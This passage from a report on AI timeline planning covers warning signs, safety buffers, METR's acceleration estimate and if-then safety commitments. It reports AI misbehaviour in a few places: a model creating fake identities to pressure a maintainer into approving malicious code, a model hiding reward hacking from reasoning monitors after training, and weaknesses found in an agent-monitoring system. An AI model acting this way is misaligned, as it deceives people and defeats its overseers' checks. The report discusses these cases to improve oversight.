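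| 2045 | The United States or China, about equally likely | AI has long been part of the economy; AI improves more slowly still, and human-level AI workers may be available to help |

Their main addition is an estimate of how much success would be worth. Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future that follows is better, so the value of such work is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of that future by multiplying four probabilities, all assuming no takeover happens.

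| Chance that humanity | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoids control by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| avoids other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| gives power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| avoids later failures to reflect or to bargain | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| **All four** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.044** | **0.068** |

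The future after a 2035 arrival comes out about 30% more valuable than after a 2027 arrival on Taylor's figures, and about 50% more on MacAskill's. A sudden burst of progress in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. Both authors rate 2045 below 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. (Taylor's four chances for 2045 multiply to 0.16, although the note gives 0.14. This doesn't change the order.)

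Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to cut it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do more good there. This comparison assumes that the two dates are equally likely. A researcher who could cut the risk by two points in the 2027 case or one point in the 2035 case should favor 2027 on that assumption, but if a 2035 arrival were twice as likely, work on 2035 would be worth more.

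Including the value of the future is right, but the 30–50% figure deserves little weight. Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates of how good the future after 2027 would be differ almost fivefold, and they admit that they could easily have put 2027 first if they had done the exercise on another day.

Their advice differs by the kind of work. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should lean towards the early end of a two-to-ten-year range, because skilled people will be scarce if AI arrives soon. Funders should lean towards 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027, while a slower transition might let them pay for large numbers of AI researchers. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should tentatively look beyond ten years, because their work matters only if humanity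 avoids a takeover, which the authors think is more likely if AI arrives later.

Older models give very different answers for how fast funders should spend. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* put the best rate at 5–35% of a fund per year, with the fastest spending if AI comes by 2030 and safety is hard. In the model behind *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeds 5%, even if AI arrives early. Even at 35% a year, a fund would still have about two thirds of its money at the end of 2027. This supports Taylor and MacAskill's view that money is hard to use in the earliest case, but it is no reason to delay a good grant that is ready now.

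### Levin's master's degree

Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026) applies leverage to one person's choice between studying for a master's in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 and taking a policy job straight away. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that.

If transformative AI arrives at the median date, the end of 2033, starting work now and studying first achieve the same amount. Starting now gives seven years of work, while studying first leaves five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is equivalent to seven.

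Levin thinks someone planning for advanced AI should ask when people will make the most important decisions about it, which may be before or after any particular milestone. To estimate this, he multiplies rough figures that Greenblatt endorsed by his own guesses about leverage.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Product | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
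| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

Without the leverage column, getting the degree first scores slightly higher, with 1.4 × (25 + 20), or 63 points, against 15 + 25 + 20, or 60, for going straight to work. Both totals omit the period after 2036, which is the same either way. With leverage included, going straight to work scores 90 and studying first still scores 63. Levin compares this to a fire that is better reached immediately with a weaker hose.

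The multiplier of 3 is crude. Levin adapted it from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and he says it may be totally wrong. The next table shows how much depends on it.

| Leverage before 2029 | Straight to work | Degree first | Boost the degree would need to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 63 | 33% |
| 1.2 | 63 | 63 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 67.5 | 63 | 50% |
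| 2 | 75 | 63 | 67% |
| 3 | 90 | 63 | 100% |

Skipping the degree becomes the better choice once early work is more than 1.2 times as valuable as later work, so someone who doubts the multiplier of 3 but accepts that early work is even a quarter more valuable should still skip it. Forethought's estimate could reverse this result. If early work reduces 1.5 times as much risk, but the future it protects is worth only two thirds as much as a later one, the two effects cancel and the degree is again the better choice, by 63 to 60.

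The result is just as sensitive to the probabilities. Moving three percentage points of importance from after 2036 to before 2029 would produce a tie even without a leverage multiplier. Many forecasters shifted their timelines by more than that in November.

Levin also assumes that students contribute nothing while they study. With his multiplier of 3, a student who contributed 60% as much as a full-time worker while studying would match the person who skipped the degree. A part-time course, or a thesis on a problem that a government office needs solved in 2027, could be better than either original option.

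### A book that may come too late

Ord's own example looks more favourable to slow work. In his Forethought essay, he considers whether to write another book, which would have a five-year lead time. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive first and make the book useless, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

That loss is small compared with the differences between projects. If the book would otherwise be twice as good as the author's next-best option, it is still 1.6 times as good after the deduction. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI.

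The book has to be better still if quick work has more leverage when AI comes early. If quick work does three times as much good in that one case in five, its expected value rises from 1 to 0.2 × 3 + 0.8, or 1.4. The book would then have to be at least 1.75 times as good as the quick work, up from 1.25 times without the leverage. Ord accepts that the neglect of early arrival sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. His argument works best for people with an unusually good long project, such as an author whose last book brought many people into the field.

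The 80% also depends on Ord's distribution and his milestone. The illustrative planning distribution gives a 50% chance of top-expert AI by the end of 2030, so a book that could only be useful before that milestone would keep less than half its value. A book about how societies should use advanced AI might keep more, because people could still be deciding that afterwards.

### Hedging and betting

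Giving early arrival a larger share of effort than its probability can be a hedge or a bet. It is a hedge if it limits the loss from early arrival without staking everything on that outcome. A homeowner who sells the house and buys a boat is betting on a flood, whereas buying flood insurance would be a hedge.

A funder who sees a 20% chance of a 2027 arrival and spends 40% of this year's grant money preparing for it is hedging, since the other 60% can still support work that pays off in the 2030s. A funder who cancels every grant that takes more than a year is betting on 2027. One way to tell a hedge from a bet is to imagine that it is January 2028 and top-expert AI hasn't arrived. The first funder has spent somewhat more than necessary on early arrival, but the second has to rebuild teams whose members have found other jobs.

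Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge much more against early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on early arrival. Levin suspects the field's current division of effort may not be far from his weighted one. Neither has good data, and Delaney suggests finding out how much effort is going to each period.

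Delaney's rule of thumb is to plan around the 30th percentile, the date by which a planner thinks arrival is 30% likely. In the illustrative distribution, that is about the end of 2028, two years before the median. This date is convenient for setting a deadline for emergency plans but poor for dividing a whole budget, because it leaves out the early and late cases. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their effects across all possible arrival dates.

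### A community's portfolio and one person's choice

A community can put 44% of its effort into the years before 2029, but one person can't usefully divide their time between a job and a degree in that proportion. Most people have to choose one path, and their choices together make up the community's portfolio.

People with the same forecast should often do different things. Delaney suggests that employees of leading AI companies and key government offices concentrate on very early arrival, and that high-school students concentrate on later dates. Suppose an experienced engineer can do 10 units of good whether AI arrives early or late, while a student can do 1 unit if it arrives early and 6 if it arrives late. If both split their time equally between the two cases, together they do 5.5 units of good in the early case and 8 in the late one. If the engineer works only on early arrival and the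 student only on late, they do 10 and 6. Specializing therefore adds 4.5 units if AI arrives early and loses only 2 if it arrives late.

This goes wrong when everyone follows the same advice. If every student reads Levin's example and skips the degree, the field will be short of trained people in 2032. Someone whose options are nearly equal should find out what others are doing and take the less crowded one. Funders and career advisers see more people's choices than any one applicant does, so they can more easily notice when too many people have made the same choice.

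Individuals have less room for error than a community. A foundation can lose its whole budget for early arrival and still have money for the 2030s, but a person who empties a pension or abandons a profession may not recover. Individuals should therefore make only commitments they could live with if AI arrives late. The engineer in the example can spend 2027 on emergency safeguards at little personal risk, because those skills will still be in demand in 2035.

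## Choosing warning signs and setting thresholds

A plan tied to a date needs rewriting whenever the forecast changes, and forecasts for advanced AI have moved by years within a few months. Flood engineers have a similar problem. They know the sea will rise, but not in which decade it will become too high for the present defences, so they tie their decisions to measurements. AI planners can do the same with *warning signs*, which are observations that change the probability that a danger is near. For each sign they need a *trigger*, the level at which they begin an action agreed in advance.

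### How London plans for the sea

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates that closes across the river to keep storm tides out of London. A flood in 1953 showed the need for something like it, but it didn't come into use until 1982. A replacement might also take decades, and nobody knows exactly when London will need one.

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, assumed in its 2012 Thames Estuary 2100 plan that the sea would rise about 90 centimetres by 2100. It also checked what it would do if the water rose by 2.7 metres, and kept several options open, including higher river walls, an improved barrier and a new barrier further downstream.

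The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flow, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. Each big project has a decision point, which is the latest date engineers could start and still finish before the old defences become inadequate. The decision point comes earlier if the sea rises faster than expected, and the agency can postpone the spending if it rises more slowly.

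Regular reviews check whether the dates still hold. After the ten-year review, a 2023 update to the plan moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. Higher walls would let the barrier stay open on smaller tides, which leaves more time to maintain it. The update also calls for a decision on the barrier's future by 2040, so that whatever follows it can be working by 2070.

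Indicators need interpretation. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in 2013–14, far more than in any earlier year, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river and engineers wanted to keep the tide from adding to it. The number of closures that winter was therefore a poor measure of sea level.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a general method for plans of this kind. For each possible action, analysts work out the conditions under which it would no longer meet its goal. They then draw something like a metro map, showing which actions can follow which, and look for first steps that leave open the routes they may need later. For example, the managers of a lake that stores drinking water might cope with dry summers for decades by raising the water level a little, and they can still build something larger afterwards. They know what conditions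 would make the larger project necessary, even though they don't know what year that will happen.

### From a danger to a trigger

The same approach works for AI in five steps. For example, a developer might aim to put strong security in place before it has a model that thieves would badly want.

1. **Name the danger** precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had arrived. "Our AI becomes dangerous" is too vague. "We have a model that could replace our programmers, and a criminal group could copy it" is usable.
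2. **Find a sign that changes earlier.** Here it might be how much the company's models already speed up its programmers.
3. **Estimate two periods.** The *measurement delay* runs from the moment a model reaches a given level to the moment the person in charge knows about it. The lead time runs from then until the safeguard works.
4. **Set the trigger** and write the action beside it.
5. **Name the person who checks** the sign, how often they do it, and who gets the result.

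People easily underestimate the measurement delay. If the company checks every three months and needs a month to analyse the results, a model could reach the trigger the day after one check and go unnoticed for four months. The company should also count from the date employees get a model rather than from its public release. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR dated models by when most Anthropic staff could use them, so it could include models that Anthropic had never released.

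The person who checks the warning signs shouldn't lose a bonus or a product launch by reporting bad news. They also need access to the data, which someone outside the company may not get.

### How large a safety buffer

If a measure doubles every few months, the trigger has to be well below the danger level. Over a period of *t* months, a measure that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(t ÷ d). The measure keeps growing during both the measurement delay and the lead time, so to reach the danger level only when the safeguard is ready, it must satisfy

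trigger × 2^((measurement delay + lead time) ÷ doubling time) = danger level

which rearranges to

**trigger = danger level ÷ 2^((measurement delay + lead time) ÷ doubling time)**

The distance between the two levels is the *safety buffer*. With a measurement delay of 3 months, a lead time of 9 months and a doubling time of 4 months, the measure doubles three times before the safeguard works, so the trigger is 1/8 of the danger level. If the measure doubles every 2 months, it doubles six times, and the trigger is 1/64 of the danger level.

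Suppose a developer decides that the danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a person a working month, or about 160 hours. The trigger is then a time horizon of 20 hours with the slower doubling and 2.5 hours with the faster one. A model with a time horizon of 14 hours, METR's figure from earlier in 2026, would reach the first trigger in about two months and would have passed the second about five months ago.

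Flood planners have an easier calculation because the sea rises by a few millimetres a year rather than doubling. At 4 millimetres a year, a project that takes 30 years needs a margin of 12 centimetres, and if the sea rose twice as fast it would need 24. The same change in speed would square the AI planner's margin, from a factor of 8 to a factor of 64, because the growth is exponential.

Planners usually can't change the doubling time, but they can shorten the delay and the lead time by checking monthly, signing a contract in advance and rehearsing the procedure. If they halve the combined total from 12 months to 6, the trigger for a two-month doubling time rises back to 1/8, so these preparations can make up for much faster AI progress.

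The formula assumes a constant doubling time. If the measure began to double every two months, a planner who set the trigger at 1/8, expecting 12 months' notice, would get only 6, and the safeguard would be ready six months after the danger arrived.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled compared with its baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025, which suggests that something like this may have happened. Thresholds set during that period may therefore now give much less warning than intended.

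The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try those models.

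The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the fullest account of the result. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

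The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Most of the METR team settled on a factor of about two, partly because of evidence readers can't see, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

The table shows how the trigger changes across this range, assuming that the time horizon used to double every four months and that a given gain on the index always corresponds to the same number of doublings.

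| Speed compared with before | Doubling time | Trigger if delay and lead time total 12 months | Trigger if they total 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 4 months | 12.5% of the danger level | 50% |
| 1.3x | 3.1 months | 6.7% | 41% |
| 1.4x | 2.9 months | 5.4% | 38% |
| 2x | 2 months | 1.6% | 25% |
| 3x | 1.3 months | 0.2% | 12.5% |

With 12 months to cover, the trigger at 1.3x is more than 30 times the trigger at 3x, so METR's range is too wide to give a useful threshold. With 4 months to cover, the two triggers differ by only a factor of about three. A planner who finds the first column of triggers unusable should start the slow work now and keep a trigger only for the quick final steps.

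The cause of the acceleration matters too, because a speed-up from hiring would level off when the hiring did, while one from AI could lead to better AI that speeds up progress further. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. This doesn't rule out Tadepalli's suggestion that computing power for experiments helped. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR's estimate of 80% for AI's share was subjective. But Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

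Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

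Thresholds can also be more precise than the measurements used to test them. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Using figures from the private version of the report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Nobody can measure research speed well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a company with a trigger at 2 should have treated it as reached. Writing the rule as "act if the plausible range includes 2" would have avoided an argument over whether the trigger had been reached.

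The result also comes from one company. AP (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, without mentioning that METR was measuring well-specified tasks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. Google was assessing itself, and it may be behind Anthropic in using AI for research. A government planner who cares about whichever company reaches advanced AI first should still use the Anthropic figure, but someone planning for AI in hospitals should give it much less weight.

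### Comparing the candidates

No single measure is a good warning sign for every danger. The five most common ones mislead in different ways.

| Sign | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task time horizon | The length of coding task, in human working time, that AI can complete | The test runs out of hard tasks, and nobody knows exactly how long people need for them |
| Coding uplift | How much faster programmers work with AI | Programmers misjudge their own speed, and experiments miss the heaviest users |
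| Revenue | How much customers will pay | Totals can speed up because one company is overtaking another |
| Capability index | Performance across many benchmarks | The score depends on which benchmarks go in, and models may outgrow them |
| Incidents | Harm and near misses that somebody noticed | Counts depend on how much people use AI and how hard they look |

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project still considered METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding. Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing are more reliable than estimates of its length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person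 typically differs from another, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%.

At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 amounts to nearly five months of progress. A planner can therefore use the time horizon to estimate how fast AI is improving, but needs a wide margin around any specific number of hours. New trends also take time to confirm. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first suggested that progress had sped up when it had only six data points from the faster period. Results from later models supported this, but a planner who had waited for strong evidence would have missed the change for months.

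Coding uplift is closer to what a developer wants to know because it measures help with real work. The safety buffer formula applies to uplift minus one, since the simple uplift forecast assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. Suppose the danger begins at an uplift of 20x, the buffer must cover 12 months, and the doubling time is four months. Uplift minus one would double three times in that period, so the trigger is 19 ÷ 8, or about 2.4, which means an uplift of 3.4x. Estimates differ on whether Anthropic had reached that level by the spring of 2026. Its staff reported 4x, while Kokotajlo later estimated 2x.

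Experiments tend to understate how much AI speeds up work, while surveys tend to overstate it. METR's experiment probably understates the speedup because keen users of AI stayed away. METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. These figures may differ partly because an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

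In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Counting output avoids asking people how they feel, but it requires other assumptions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, calculates that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. AI often writes long code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. A trigger based on uplift should specify both the instrument and the number, for example "3.4x in the staff survey, with the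 same questions each time", so that people can't later choose whichever instrument gives the answer they want.

Revenue is harder to inflate than a test score, because customers have to pay. Nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding tool was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The combined growth rate may have risen because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, was becoming a larger share of the total, while OpenAI had been growing only three- to fourfold.

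Combined revenue can grow faster each year even when no company's growth rate rises. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue rises from 11 to 45, then 222.5, then about 1,429. That is growth of 4.1-fold, 4.9-fold and 6.4-fold. Planners should therefore track companies separately before they treat revenue as a sign of faster progress.

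A capability index reduces the effect of quirks in individual tests, but its scores become less certain when most of its benchmarks are too easy for the best models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's account of how it uses the measure, reports that this had already happened with Claude Mythos Preview. The index's slope also reflects the research that went into building a model, not how much that model will help to build the next one, which is a serious weakness if the danger is a feedback loop.

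When analysts plot the score of the best model released so far, more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Epoch AI checks for this by drawing a straight line from each record-setting model to the next, rather than keeping the score flat until the next record.

Incidents provide evidence of how AI systems behave, which no measure of ability can. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. One such case is a good reason to investigate, whatever the trend. Incident counts are much harder to interpret. If the number of incidents doubles while the number of AI agents triples, the rate per agent has fallen by a third. Better monitoring can also raise the count by catching incidents that would have been missed. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks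 examining how OpenAI monitored its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the system, so a month with no recorded incidents there would have been weak evidence that none had happened. OpenAI has since fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems.

Uplift is probably the best main sign for the developer worried about theft, with the time horizon as a check on the speed of progress. A government worried about unemployment would learn more from revenue in each industry. Neither should wait for incidents if the first one could do irreversible harm.

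### How much a false alarm matters

Even a good warning sign sometimes appears when the danger isn't near. A sign's *hit rate* is how often it appears when the danger is near, and its *false-alarm rate* is how often it appears when the danger isn't near. For example, a sign might have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and a planner might start with a 20% probability that top-expert AI will arrive by the end of 2027.

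In 100 such situations, arrival is early in 20, and the sign appears in 16 of those. Arrival is late in the other 80, and the sign appears in 16 of those too. Seeing the sign therefore raises the probability of early arrival from 20% to 50% (16 ÷ 32), but half of the alarms are still false.

A second warning sign with the same hit and false-alarm rates helps a lot if it is independent of the first, meaning their errors are unrelated.

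| What the planner sees | Probability of early arrival |
|---|---|
| Both signs | 80% |
| One sign, without checking the other | 50% |
| One sign but not the other | 20% |
| Neither sign | 1.5% |

The planner can use different rows for different measures. In the earlier illustrative comparison of costs, cheap preparation was worthwhile at probabilities above about 3.5%, and full commitment only above 54.5%. The planner should therefore prepare before seeing any sign. One sign isn't quite enough to justify full commitment, but two are. If neither appears, preparation is no longer worth its cost unless it would also be useful after a late arrival.

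A company can also decide how many signs it needs to see before acting. If it acts on either sign, it will catch 96% of early arrivals but raise a false alarm in 36% of late ones. If it waits for both, it will catch only 64% of early arrivals but raise a false alarm in 4% of late ones. Acting on either sign suits a step that is easy to reverse, such as more frequent testing, while waiting for both suits something like moving half the staff to new work.

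But these figures depend heavily on the two signs being independent, which is rare in AI. The time horizon and the capability index both measure performance on tasks with clear answers. If a company trains its models on such tasks, both measures can rise while little else changes. Suppose the second sign copies the first half of the time and is independent the other half. Seeing both then raises the probability to only 60%, not 80%. If the second sign always copies the first, the probability stays at 50%.

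Planners therefore gain more from adding a different kind of warning sign than from improving the first. Revenue, incidents and an outside evaluator's interviews have their own faults, but flawed benchmark questions won't affect all of them.

Frequent checks increase the chance of a false alarm. If a monthly check has a 2% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. The company could require a second reading a month later before it acts. To allow for that extra month, it would have to set the trigger about 16% lower at a four-month doubling time, which is reasonable if it avoids an expensive mistake. At a two-month doubling time, the trigger would have to be 29% lower, and running two separate tests in the same week would be better.

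### When a sign stops working

A warning sign that is reliable when a planner chooses it can become unreliable later, especially if someone trains AI systems to avoid showing it. For example, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Google found that, in one training run, a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally been affecting what the model wrote in its reasoning.

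*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features that usually accompany hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the words would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

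Of every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as those features, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to 80.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in what the model wrote. The run was small and not part of any product, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

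The change matters most when the model's reasoning doesn't mention hacking. Suppose a monitor starts with a 20% probability that a solution involved a hack, and the model mentions hacking in 20% of honest solutions. Before training, reasoning with no mention of hacking would lower that probability to about 3%. After training, it would lower the probability only to about 10%, so a monitor who hadn't noticed the change would miss about three times as many hacks as expected.

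Developers can sometimes detect this by testing the sign on cases where they already know the answer. They could give each new model tasks with a known shortcut and measure how often, when the model takes the shortcut, its reasoning mentions it. If that share falls below a level they set beforehand, they should stop treating clean reasoning as reassuring and rely on checks of the finished work.

This test needs to be run on every new model soon after training. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for that ability didn't exist yet.

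## Linking test results to safeguards and release decisions

A developer that watches for warning signs also has to decide in advance how each test result will affect whether it keeps training a model, lets employees use it or releases it. The usual tool is the *if-then commitment*, which Holden Karnofsky set out in 2024 in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model's release or development if they aren't.

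### A promise without a date

Karnofsky thought such promises could appeal both to people who expect a dangerous capability soon and to people who expect it much later or never. The two groups can accept the same promise without agreeing on timing, because the first expects it to bring strong safeguards soon and the second expects it to require little more than regular testing. Suppose the tests cost 1 unit over the next two years and the safeguards, if needed, cost 10. Someone who thinks the capability is 80% likely to appear in that time would expect a total cost of 9 units, while someone who puts the chance at 5% would expect 1.5.

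Forecasts of when a capability will arrive still matter when a safeguard takes longer to prepare than the warning that tests give, because the company then has to start before any test result obliges it to. Someone who expects the capability in 2045 will regard that early spending as a waste. Karnofsky suggests that companies plan from their own forecasts, so that the security team is large enough by the time they expect to need it. The company's promise specifies what must be ready, but a planner still needs a probability distribution over arrival dates to decide when to begin the slow work.

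### The parts of a commitment

In Karnofsky's main example, the *threat* is that an AI model could act as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could make one. The *tripwire capability* is the ability that would make strong safeguards necessary. Here, it is the ability to advise a malicious non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

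Many harmful abilities would make poor tripwires. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, even after society had reacted. AI that helps fraudsters might not qualify, because banks would spend more to catch them. He also left out risks that a developer can remove quickly and cheaply, because the developer should do so as soon as the risk looks plausible. His six candidates include much cheaper mass persuasion, faster discovery of software flaws and the automation of AI research.

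*Tests* have to measure how close a model is to the tripwire, and a *safety buffer* requires safeguards to be in place before the model reaches it. The size of the buffer depends on how fast the capability grows. Buffers have been hard to measure in practice. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, mentioned a sixfold buffer in model scale. In the policy's public history, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer, because its methods couldn't predict abilities confidently enough.

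A sixfold buffer may also be too small now. Anthropic's current policy gives an example of normal progress in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. At twice that pace, it lasts about five. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. At the faster pace, a model could therefore cross the whole buffer between two evaluations.

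The safeguards in Karnofsky's example must reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the dangerous advice, and must make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights. Protecting the weights matters even if the model refuses every dangerous request, because anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing.

If a developer can't meet these conditions, it shouldn't release the model or even store it. Few companies would finish an expensive training run and then delete the result, so to keep this commitment, a company would probably have to pause development before its models reached the tripwire.

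Somebody also has to check that the safeguards work. Karnofsky suggests a team, perhaps from outside the company, that attacks the safeguards and approves them only if it can't break them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders, who also have a product to launch, have the final say on whether to accept the advice. A board committee oversees their decisions.

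### A ladder of tests

In the most informative test for the weapons example, researchers would give untrained people basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that didn't have the model. Nobody could run that test, so Karnofsky describes several substitutes, each quicker and less realistic than the last.

In the most realistic test, people attempt laboratory tasks as hard as the real ones, but with harmless materials. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future AI over a chat service. This shows where novices get stuck, although it doesn't test any existing model, and testers can turn the conversations into questions for a model. If novices do little better with the expert's help, the threat may be smaller than people feared. The quickest tests are sets of questions about biology or chemistry.

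| Test | If the model does badly | If the model does well |
|---|---|---|
| Human trial with harmless materials | Good evidence that this model lacks the capability | Strong reason to assume that it has the capability |
| Questions drawn from novices' conversations with experts | Fairly good evidence that it lacks the capability | It could give useful advice, but novices might still fail in the laboratory |
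| Quick question set | Good evidence that it lacks the capability | Very little, because knowing facts is much easier than guiding a project |

A quick test can provide strong evidence that a model lacks a tripwire capability, but only weak evidence that it has one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has the capability. A model that has it passes the question set 98% of the time, and one that lacks it passes 70% of the time. Failing lowers the probability from 20% to about 1.6%, but passing raises it only to 26%.

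A human trial could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty. Suppose novices succeed in 80% of trials if the model has the capability and in 5% if it doesn't. Success then raises the probability that the model has the capability from 26% to 85%, and failure lowers it to 7%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why developers begin with the quick test and pay for the slow one only if the model passes.

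A failure is also less reassuring if the test didn't bring out the model's full ability. In its first year of testing, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. If poor prompting made a capable model fail the question set 20% of the time instead of 2%, a failure would lower the probability that the model is capable only from 20% to 14%. A test can also overstate a model's ability, when the model has memorised similar questions from its training data but can't use the knowledge in practice.

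Karnofsky uses the term *limit evals* for the hardest tests that somebody could run within about a year. A model that passes them might still be unable to help a real attacker, who works in messier conditions. But no practical test would be left to show this, so he argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly.

### ASL-3 and the grey zone

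Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the American government's rules for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-3 called for strong measures against misuse and enough security to stop most non-state thieves. In May 2025, the company applied ASL-3 to its new model Claude Opus 4. It did so without having established that the model had the weapons capability that would require ASL-3, because it could no longer rule this out.

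The measures were narrower than "strong security" might suggest, since Anthropic had amended the security standard earlier that month so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The most visible protection was *classifiers*, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The present policy keeps them, along with exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls.

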